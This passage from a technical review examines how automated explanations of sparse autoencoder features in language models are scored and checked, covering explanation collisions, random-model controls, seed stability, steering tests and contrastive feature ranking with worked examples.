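The generative scores roughly doubled, while the predictive scores rose much less. We would expect this if SAGE mainly narrows explanations that are too broad. The one-pass explanation of a Qwen feature was English contractions with "n't". SAGE found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, and narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't". Another one-pass explanation described land-based habitats and animals, but the feature responds to the word "terrestrial". SAGE also has an advantage on the generative test, which resembles the test it uses to revise its explanations.

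Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, ranked each feature's original explanation together with up to four revisions. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance, so the results do not establish that revising helped. Some individual revisions do look convincing. For example, one feature's original explanation was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the paper's agent found that the feature responds to informal French.

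Liu and colleagues measured both how often a feature activates on texts that fit its explanation and how often it stays inactive on texts just outside it. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the two rates. On 100 Gemma-2-2b features, their agent's initial explanations scored 82.1% and its final ones scored 91.4%, while SAGE scored 78.3%. The agent runs up to ten rounds and keeps the highest-scoring explanation, so part of the gain may be luck.

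Testing a feature on texts just outside its explanation can reveal only errors close to that explanation. An agent checking the explanation "days of the week" would probably test months and holidays, but it would have no reason to try a sentence about Philadelphia. To find unrelated meanings, the agent has to start from the feature's activations. Liu and colleagues' agent can do this by inserting every token in the vocabulary into a short template and recording which ones activate the feature. In some cases it found activating tokens that were missing from the corpus examples. A template with one variable token will still miss meanings that require a longer context.

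Parkhamchuk and Payne found no overall gain when they scored their agent with standard tests on corpus text. On 27 features, its explanations averaged 80.9% for detection and 76.5% for fuzzing, compared with 85.1% and 78.8% for Delphi's one-pass explanations. The agent corrected the "on" explanation, but it also spent 45 attempts rewording another for a gain of two percentage points. It rarely tested the features' effects on the model's output because doing so would not raise its scores.

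Experts who could test prompts and steer the model did much worse than either, scoring 58.0% on detection and 58.9% on fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne call this weak evidence that the quality of the SAE's features limits the scores. The judge may be a more likely cause of the low scores. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Adding two uncommon phrases should hardly change which texts an explanation fits, so the judge probably applied the longer wording less accurately. Paulo and colleagues had found no such gap between human and automatic explanations.

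Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At those prices, re-explaining all the features in Li and colleagues' tool would cost about $166,000 to $724,000, compared with about $70 for one-pass explanations by GPT-4o mini. Running an agent on the ten best matches for a query would cost $4 to $17.

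## What a high score leaves open: shared explanations and random controls

An accurate explanation may fit many other features just as well, so a researcher can't use it to choose between them. It may also describe a feature that would exist even if the model had learned nothing. Detection and similar scores can fail to reveal either problem, because they only measure how well one explanation matches one feature's activations.

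### One explanation for many features

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls it a descriptive collision when several distinct features have the same explanation. To see how common this is, McCann analysed 722 features from Gemma-2-2b and the small model Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues had explained these features by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a study of how groups of features jointly produce a behaviour.

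The 722 features had only 235 different explanations. Of these, 129 applied to one feature each, and the other 106 were shared among the remaining 593 features (82.1%). The most common, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. The average explanation applied to 3.07 features, but most features were in the larger groups, so a feature picked at random shared its explanation with at least 19 others on average.

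McCann also measures in bits how far an explanation narrows down the choice of feature. One bit halves the number of candidates, so identifying one of N features takes log₂ N bits. If n_a features carry explanation a, reading it leaves log₂ n_a bits unresolved. The average number of bits that the explanations do resolve is

I = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

where the sum runs over the different explanations. Suppose four of eight features have the explanation "plural nouns", two have "she", and two have explanations of their own. Identifying one feature takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The explanations leave (4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 = 1.25 bits unresolved on average, so they resolve 1.75 bits, or 58%. For the 722 features, the explanations resolve 6.65 of 9.50 bits (70%). The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

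A concept search can't make that choice, because identical explanations have identical embeddings. All 101 "plural nouns" features therefore have the same similarity to any query. A threshold rule returns all of them or none. A top-10 rule returns at most ten, and which ones it returns depends on how the software orders ties. If the software keeps tied features in storage order, with early layers first, a layer ranking based on the top matches will also favour early layers. Small differences in wording break the ties, but not in a useful way. For example, nineteen features have the explanation "plural NPs" (noun phrases), and whether they rank above or below "plural nouns" depends on how the embedding model treats the abbreviation.

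The people who wrote the short explanations often included details in their notes that the explanations leave out. Their notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, multiple languages and the prediction of "are" and "were". For 39 of the 70 features with a note, the note qualifies the explanation with a word such as "mostly" or "except". A search that uses only the short explanations misses these distinctions.

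### Do automatic explanations collide as often?

The 82.1% partly reflects which features Marks and colleagues explained. The 15 most common explanations all concern nouns, verbs or pronouns, so a more varied sample of 722 features would probably have fewer shared explanations. But a complete SAE has many thousands of features, which creates more opportunities for features to share an explanation.

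The count also combines two models and many layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places, and 60 of the 106 shared explanations occur in at least two layers. Anyone who has already chosen an SAE only has to tell apart the features in it, so the 2.85 bits overstate their difficulty. But the "plural nouns" features still average nearly six per place, and all ten features with the explanation "she" are in a single place.

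McCann expects features to share automatic explanations even more often, because explainers write in a narrower style and short phrases can't distinguish so many features. But short phrases could distinguish them. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow a trillion combinations, and if only one in a million made sense, that would still leave a million phrases, more than twice the 425,984 features in Li and colleagues' tool. People may also reuse a phrase deliberately to sort features into categories. An explainer that handles each feature separately has nothing to keep its wording consistent, so its explanations may often be nearly identical but seldom exactly the same.

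McCann did not test automatic explanations, and no published study appears to have counted the exact duplicates on Neuronpedia, though this would require little more than sorting the list. *SAEExplainer* (2026) comes closest. For 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it compared the cosine similarity of their decoder directions with the embedding similarity of their explanations. Features with very different directions should not have nearly identical explanations. By this standard, the paper's own trained explainer distinguished features better than Neuronpedia's explanations, which tended to be broader. This is evidence that automatic explanations of different features can be nearly identical, but it does not show how many features share an explanation.

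*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) ran a smaller test on five features about coffee in a single SAE. For each feature, the researchers chose ten words that should strongly activate it according to its explanation, then measured how all five features responded to each set. They concluded that the explanations were unsuitable for telling the features apart. The test used hand-picked words, so it may have missed differences that depend on longer contexts.

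A large SAE commonly has several features for one concept. In Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude, a single San Francisco feature in an SAE with one million features became two in an SAE with four million and eleven in one with 34 million. Other features are near-duplicates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts two features as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7. It describes two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that activates on "the" and another that activates on "the", "whose" and the possessive "'s". The explanation "determiners such as 'the'" would suit both, although only the second activates on "whose".

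### Testing an explanation against similar features

McCann gives a short proof that detection scoring can't reveal collisions. If two features have the same explanation and activate on exactly the same test texts, they get the same score. The proof is correct, but it covers the case where a collision matters least for finding a concept, since either feature would detect the concept equally well in those texts.

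Detection can reveal some cases where features that behave differently share an explanation. Suppose one feature explained as "plural nouns" activates only in algebra. Most random passages contain a plural noun, so the judge would wrongly accept many of the non-activating texts and the score would fall. For a rarer property, random non-activating texts would seldom expose the problem, as in the "stop" example.

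To test directly whether an explanation distinguishes a feature f from similar ones, McCann proposes discrimination scoring:

1. Run a corpus through the model and record which texts activate each feature.
2. Find the k features whose activating texts overlap most with those of f. The overlap is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
3. For each such feature g, draw pairs of texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f.
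4. Give a judge model the explanation of f and have it estimate, for each text, the probability that f activates.

The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher probability. If f activates on 40 texts, g on 50, and 30 activate both, the overlap is 30 / 60 = 0.50. Each pair then contains one of the 10 texts that activate only f and one of the 20 that activate only g. With the explanation "plural nouns", the judge has no basis for choosing between them and should be right about half the time. With "plural nouns in algebra", it could be right nearly every time.

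Unlike the similar texts that Ma and colleagues use as negatives, McCann's come from particular competing features, as EleutherAI's counterexamples did.

McCann has not applied the score to any explanations, and the definition needs some changes. It counts a pair as correct only if one probability is strictly higher, so a judge that gives both texts the same probability scores 0 instead of 0.5. If every text that activates a "trees" feature also activates a broader "plants" feature, no texts activate only "trees", and the two can't be compared. The judge also has to assess many texts, 64 per feature if there are eight similar features and four pairs for each.

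McCann's alternative is to divide an explanation's detection score by the number of features that have that explanation. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, would become 0.95 / 101 = 0.009. This requires no new judgements, but it counts only exact matches, so adding a different meaningless word to each explanation would remove the penalty.

### Explaining features of a random model

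An explanation that picks out a single feature can still reveal little about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A Llama model explained 100 features per SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The table shows the versions they compared and the results for the largest model.

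| Version | Vectors for the tokens | Other weights | Fuzzing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Trained | Trained | Well above chance |
| All weights randomised | Random | Random | Similar to the trained model |
| All but the token vectors randomised | Trained | Random | Similar to the trained model |
| Model before training | Random | Random | Similar to the trained model |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Trained | Near chance |

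These results are less surprising given that even a random model normally gives each token a fixed vector. Every time "plant" appears, the same direction enters the residual stream, and an SAE can learn that direction as a feature. The feature's top-activating examples all contain "plant", so the explainer writes "the word 'plant'", and the judge easily predicts the activations. The explanation is correct, although the model has learned nothing about plants. In the control, "plant" gets a different vector each time, so the SAE has no recurring direction to learn.

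Random layers don't necessarily destroy this structure. Suppose the vector entering a layer is x = D s, where each column of D is the direction of one pattern in the text and s is a list of amounts that are mostly zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

W x = (W D) s

The directions change from D to W D, but s stays the same, so each direction still corresponds to the same pattern. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, the outputs of small random networks could still be described with few directions, sometimes more easily than the inputs. The researchers leave open how much each effect contributes to the results for Pythia.

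The features of trained and random models did differ in how many tokens they activated on. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all of a feature's activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random ones and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, however, because the control's features had high entropy too.

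A feature explained as "the word 'plant'" is therefore weak evidence that the model has a concept of plants. A feature that activates on "oak", "fern" and "photosynthesis" is better evidence, because random token vectors contain nothing that would lead an SAE to group those words.

Earlier experiments found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. They argue that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way most words are. They claim only that high average scores can't establish that SAEs find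 more in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing more.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
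- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can change, but their cosine similarity to the starting values must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o mini explained 200 features per SAE and then judged 50 activating and 50 random texts for each feature. In the paper's summary comparison, the partly random SAEs score 0.87 on this test and the fully trained ones 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

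The three restrictions are not equally relevant to explanations, though. The test checks only whether an explanation predicts a feature's activations. The encoder produces those activations, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. The soft-frozen version of the same SAE design averaged 0.88.

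The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, so a decoder direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting value and still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction it needs to learn (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start is very unlikely to let a feature align closely with a given target, but this does not rule out a cosine of 0.6. When they raised the minimum cosine with the starting value to 0.95, which lowers the possible alignment to about 0.3, the SAE explained less of the model's activity, but its scores on the other tests changed little.

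The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, averaged over three runs. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other facts.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
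| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version comes close to the trained SAE in every column. Across all models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The explanation scores come from a single run, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 has no error estimate. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

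Their experiment on artificial data is harder to discount, because they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They built vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others, and trained four SAE designs on these vectors. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly found the frequent ones. If SAEs trained on real models behave similarly, a search for a rare concept could fail because the SAE never learned the concept's direction, even though the model uses it.

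### Training again with another seed

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second SAE trained on the same model and data should learn it too, even when it starts from different random weights. These starting weights are set by a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in an SAE with about 131,000 features for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B.

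In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed, to see which features recur. Each SAE had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's decoder direction. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%.

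Automatic explanations of unstable features were often about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Explanations of stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "words related to peace and calmness". The table shows how often three words appeared in explanations with a detection score above 0.7.

| Word in the explanation | Unstable features | Stable features |
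|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Given only the explanations, GPT-5 identified a feature's group with 88% accuracy in a test on 50 features from each group. But stable features are far more common in the SAE. The percentages in the table come from 1,020 unstable and 6,547 stable features, so "substring" appears in the explanations of about 400 unstable features and 740 stable ones. This means a feature with an explanation about spelling is still more likely to be stable than unstable.

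Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones where explanation scores did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many explanations still had high detection scores. It is therefore useful to check whether a feature recurs with a new seed, as well as running a detection test.

An unstable feature may still reflect real structure in the model. The unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same part of the model's activation space, though their individual directions differed. Suppose a model represents 20 patterns with directions that all lie in one plane. Many sets of directions can describe that plane, and each SAE may learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data of this kind, and the SAEs trained on it found the plane every time but recovered the individual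 directions poorly. They caution that this mechanism may not account for every unstable feature in a real model. Switching off unstable features also affected GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how much less often unstable features activate.

Feature instability may be less of a problem in the models that concept searches usually cover. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 features at three layers of Gemma-2-2b, 0.5 to 4.2% of features were unstable and 56 to 68% were stable. In GPT-2, SAEs with learned thresholds, like those in Gemma Scope, had fewer unstable features than TopK SAEs with similar reconstruction quality.

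Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across their runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its average explanation score was slightly higher (0.85 versus 0.82). A simpler check for a single matched feature is to look for a similar decoder direction in another SAE trained on the same layer. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the same layer differ in more than their starting weights, so a missing match there would be weaker evidence against the feature than in the GPT-2 experiments.

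## Checking a matched feature on new text and by changing its activation

A feature may not respond to the concept someone searched for, even if its explanation fits and it recurs in several SAEs. To check the match, a researcher has to run new text through the model and see where the feature activates. If the researcher also wants the feature to make the model write about the concept, they then have to change its activation and read the output, because a feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

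### Choosing texts for an activation test

In ConceptViz, the user can type any text. The tool runs it through the model, passes each token's vector through the SAE's encoder, and displays the feature's activation at every token. It can also list other features that activate strongly on a selected token.

The result depends on the texts chosen. If every test sentence uses the word "plant" and is about vegetation, three different features would all pass the test. The invented sentences below can be used to tell them apart.

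| Text | Feature for the word "plant" | Feature for vegetation | Feature for "plant" in its botanical sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener watered the plant | Active | Active | Active |
| Ferns and moss covered the forest floor | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| The car maker closed its engine plant | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The train left at noon | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

In the factory sentence, "car maker" and "engine" have to come before "plant", because Gemma processes text from left to right. In "The plant makes engines", nothing before "plant" indicates a factory, so a good vegetation feature might well activate on that word.

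Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built a benchmark of words with several meanings. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For each sentence, they found the feature with the highest activation on the shared word. Ideally, "space" has the same top feature in two sentences about gaps and a different one in a sentence about astronauts.

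In GPT-2 small, different meanings of a word produced different top features more often from about the sixth of the 12 layers onwards. This makes sense if the model needs several layers to work out a word's meaning from its context. But Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activations gets the best possible result on this measure, because its top feature almost always differs. Some of the improvement with depth could be noise. If Gemma-2-2b behaves similarly, the factory sentence matters most for matches in early layers.

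Activations on the start-of-text token should not count. Paulo and colleagues discarded them for Gemma after learning that the SAEs had not been trained on that token.

### The activation-similarity matrix

Hand-written sentences test only the meanings their author thought of. To look for others, ConceptViz takes passages from the corpus with various levels of activation and ranks them twice, once by the feature's highest activation in the passage and once by the embedding similarity between the passage and the feature's explanation. It plots the passages in an activation-similarity matrix, with similarity rank on the horizontal axis and activation rank on the vertical axis.

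If the explanation is good, the passages that resemble it most should also activate the feature most, so the points should lie near the diagonal. Points in two of the corners suggest errors:

- **Upper left (high activation, low similarity).** The feature may respond to something the explanation leaves out, which would lower recall.
- **Lower right (low activation, high similarity).** The explanation may cover text that does not reliably activate the feature, which would lower precision.

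Embedding similarity is a weak substitute for a judge model here because it compares the explanation with the whole passage, while the feature activates on individual tokens. A long court report that mentions one houseplant could correctly activate a plant feature and still land in the upper left corner. A judge model could detect the mention and accept the passage as a match.

Ranking also hides the size of the differences. Passages with similarities between 0.31 and 0.35 would spread across the plot as widely as passages with similarities between 0.1 and 0.9. A passage at the bottom may still activate the feature, only less strongly than the rest of the sample. The corners are therefore more useful for choosing which passages to read than for counting errors.

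### The "plant" and "superhero" cases

Li and colleagues had two experts demonstrate these checks. One expert typed "plant", then reworded the query and chose layer 4, as described earlier. On that layer's map, the expert zoomed in from a scientific region to clusters about food and the environment and found feature 983, whose explanation was "references to plants and plant-related topics". Forms of the word, such as "plants" and "planted", appeared in both the feature's vocabulary projection and its top-activating tokens.

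In the activation-similarity matrix, one passage that used "plant" to mean a factory had high activation but low similarity. The expert then entered new text containing the word, and the activations supported the view that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant" but is also associated with its botanical meaning.

Finally, the expert steered the model as it continued the prompt "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". When the expert amplified the feature, the continuation focused on plants and used botanical vocabulary. Without steering, the model still wrote about the garden but mentioned fewer specific plants. When the expert suppressed the feature, the text shifted towards the surroundings and the narrator's emotions.

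These checks don't fully settle what the feature means. Li and colleagues report no test sentence about vegetation that avoids the word "plant", so the feature may be inactive on text about ferns or moss. The steering prompt is also an easy test, because the model is likely to mention plants after a prompt about a garden even without steering. A prompt such as "The company decided to get rid of its oldest" would be more informative, because the model could continue it with either a factory or a tree.

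The other expert searched for "superhero" and chose feature 6610 at layer 11, whose explanation mentions superhero characters and their narratives. The feature activated strongly on superhero names. With the prompt "My favorite hero is", setting its activation high produced names such as "Dr. Strange", and setting it lower produced more general characters.

The expert then looked for other features that activate on names such as "Superman" and "Batman". Feature 12945 did, but the passages that activated it most strongly covered unrelated subjects. Feature 9638 activated on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that 9638 is specific to franchise characters and that 6610 represents heroes in general. The conclusion about 6610 holds only if it also activates on Hercules and Sun Wukong, and the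 written account does not include that result.

Both cases demonstrate how a check can correct an explanation, but they include no random features for comparison and don't count how many matches fail. A participant in the user study said that people sometimes need several attempts at steering to learn something meaningful. Anyone who keeps trying prompts until one works will tend to overrate the feature.

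### The steering formula

To steer with feature i, ConceptViz adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations at the SAE's layer:

h′ = h + α d_i

Here h is a token's residual-stream vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

Suppressing a feature this way differs from switching it off, which Cho and colleagues do by subtracting exactly what the feature contributes, z_i d_i. If the feature's activation is 3 and α is −10, steering leaves −7 d_i, as if the activation were −7, but activations are never negative on ordinary text. The garden prompt doesn't contain the word "plant", so feature 983 may have been inactive on most of it. In that case, the "suppressed" continuation shows what the model writes when pushed away from the feature's direction, not what it writes without the feature.

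A feature that detects a concept may not make the model produce it, because the feature's effect depends on how later layers use the information. For example, a model uses the word "primary" to predict that "school" comes next, so amplifying the "primary" feature described earlier made the model repeat "school". Huang and colleagues' interventions on neurons had likewise shown that an explanation that fits a neuron is a poor guide to the neuron's effect.

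### Selecting features by their effect on the output

The output score of Arad and colleagues tests for such an effect directly. They take the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most, amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 now ranks highest among the model's predictions. They then compute

P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with amplification minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is almost 1. If amplification raises the token's probability from nearly zero to 0.30, the score is about 0.30. The score needs no example texts and as little as one run of the model per feature, so it is practical to compute for every match on a shortlist.

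In one experiment, researchers steered Gemma 2 models with sampled features and counted how many of each feature's promoted tokens appeared in each continuation. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Keeping the same number of features at random gave no significant improvement. Part of the increase is expected, because the output score and the count both use the promoted tokens.

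A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model scores steered text on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table shows average scores for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as originally reported for AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
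| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing their filtered results with AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. AxBench pairs concepts with particular features, so filtering out a feature removes its pair from the average without finding a better feature for the concept. If the only plant feature someone has found gets a low output score, they know to be wary of it but still have to look for another.

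A feature with a high output score may still not produce the concept it detects. When amplified, features that score high on both input and output often promote words that usually accompany the detected word. A feature at layer 18 that detects "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", and one at layer 3 that detects "have" produced "been". An amplified "plant" feature might similarly produce "pot" or "based", and a reader who expects botanical vocabulary could easily count "pot" as a success.

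### Neighbouring features

When an SAE splits a concept across several features, the closest match may not be the best one to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) examined methods that steer with a hundred or more features at once. These methods rank features by how differently they activate on contrasting texts, such as toxic and harmless ones. The researchers kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100, though with 32 draws, a few could have done so by luck.

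The paper's own method replaces some lower-ranked features with features whose decoder directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, and gives less weight to the less similar replacements. On Gemma-2-2b, this raised the success rate for all 12 combinations of ranking method and task, but by less than 1.2 percentage points for ten of them. The largest gain was 4.2 points.

A separate comparison is better evidence that the neighbours matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with random features from the same pool, success on one task fell by 2.0 to 6.1 points. The size of this drop is uncertain because the comparison's baseline scores are one to six points lower than those in the main results for the same model and task.

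Similar directions do not guarantee related explanations. A feature about differing values in relationships had a neighbour about programming errors, with a cosine similarity of 0.44, whereas a feature explained as strong frustration or anger had a neighbour explained as profanity and strong negative emotions, with a similarity of only 0.20. Someone who has found a plant feature can use its neighbours as further candidates, but should run the same test sentences on them instead of trusting the similarity or the explanation.

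### Testing on more than one prompt

The effect of a feature can also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) switched off each feature in at least eight contexts and compared the changes in the model's logits. They used three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Few features changed the logits in the same direction every time.

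Features associated with facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects that varied along a few directions. Features associated with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense for copying because the word to copy changes with each prompt. The study did not sample features for everyday topics such as plants, but its results are still a good reason not to judge any feature by one prompt about a garden.

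Hoang and colleagues compared the output from x̂ − z_i d_i with the output from the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, rather than the output from the model's original activations, h. The SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing h with x̂ changes the output even if every feature stays on. Comparing with the output from h would have mixed the feature's effect with this reconstruction error.

Removing any strongly active feature may disturb the output, so random features are also a useful comparison. Cho and colleagues paired each single-word feature with random features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the random ones. But the effect was often small. For content nouns, the category that would include "plant", the average drop was 0.063,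 which lowers a word's odds by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. The effects also differed between families of SAEs, so Cho and colleagues recommend repeating the test after switching to another family.

### A checking procedure

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) offers a sensible order for these checks, although it concerns a physics model. It first tests whether a feature tracks a concept on data not used to select it, then whether the feature is selective, and finally whether it has a causal effect. A search for "plant" could apply these steps as follows.

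1. Before looking at any activations, write 40 sentences for each row of the table of test sentences, with the clues to the meaning placed before the word "plant". Set half of each group aside. Writing them first prevents the choice of sentences from favouring a particular feature.
2. Run the other half through the model and compare the ten closest matches, along with their neighbours. Keep the feature that best separates vegetation from everything else. If it is inactive on ferns and moss, it is not a general plant feature. If it activates on engine plants, it is not specific to vegetation.
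3. Test the chosen feature on the sentences set aside. This guards against a feature that won by luck. Even if it activates on all 20 sentences in a group, it could still miss up to 14% of similar ones (at 95% confidence).
4. Have a judge model read corpus passages from the whole range of activation, with the activating tokens marked. This can reveal common meanings that the test sentences missed, but not meanings absent from the corpus. Someone who only needs a detector can stop here.
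5. To find out whether the model uses the feature, switch it off in many contexts and compare the result with the unchanged reconstruction. Do the same with random features of similar activation. This rules out reconstruction error, and makes it unlikely that any equally active feature would have had the same effect.
6. To use the feature for steering, compute its output score, then amplify it on about 50 prompts that do not suggest plants. Include random features that shift the model's predictions equally strongly, and have a judge rate the texts without knowing which feature produced them. If the plant feature's texts mention vegetation no more often than the others, steering with it does not produce the concept.

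## Finding features from example texts instead of explanations

A researcher who has written test sentences for a concept can also use them to find its features. They collect texts with the concept and texts without it, run both sets through the model, and rank every feature in an SAE by how well its activation separates the two sets. This method doesn't use explanations, so it can find features that have no explanation or whose explanation leaves out the concept. The Italy feature described earlier, which GPT-4o explained as the names of researchers, came from such a ranking.

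### Ranking criteria

An SAE gives each feature one activation per token, but the labels usually apply to whole texts, so researchers combine each feature's activations across a text into one number. Using the highest activation picks up even a single mention of the concept, while using the share of active tokens favours features that stay active throughout the text.

The simplest criterion is the difference of means, which is the feature's average on texts with the concept minus its average on the others. The AUC, familiar from earlier tests, compares every text with the concept to every text without it and counts ties as half. A third option is the correlation between the feature and the label. For yes-or-no values, this is the Matthews correlation:

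MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Among texts that contain the concept, TP is the number on which the feature is active and FN is the number on which it is inactive. FP and TN are the corresponding counts for texts without the concept. In the invented example below, feature A responds to the word "plant" and feature B responds to vegetation.

| Text | Has the concept | Feature A | Feature B |
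|---|---|---|---|
| She watered the plant | Yes | 9 | 2 |
| Ferns covered the forest floor | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| An oak grew by the gate | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| The plant needs more light | Yes | 11 | 1 |
| The train left at noon | No | 0 | 0 |
| He paid the bill | No | 0 | 0 |
| The soup was cold | No | 0 | 1 |
| Prices rose in May | No | 0 | 0 |

Feature A averages 5 on the plant texts and 0 on the others, so its difference of means is 5. For the AUC, pairing each plant text with each of the others gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A is higher on the plant text in 8 pairs and ties in the other 8, so its AUC is (8 + 4) / 16 = 0.75. It is active on two of the four plant texts and on none of the others, so its Matthews correlation is (2 × 4 − 0 × 2) / √(2 × 4 × 4 × 6) = 0.58.

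| Criterion | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5.00 | 1.75 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The difference of means is higher for A only because A's activations are larger. Cohen's d, which adjusts for this, is 1.21 for A and 2.58 for B. Two studies of models that control robots adapt these criteria. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) multiplies Cohen's d by how often the feature is active, which lowers the rank of rare features. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) filters out features that are rare or similarly active in both sets, then uses all the remaining features together instead of a short list.

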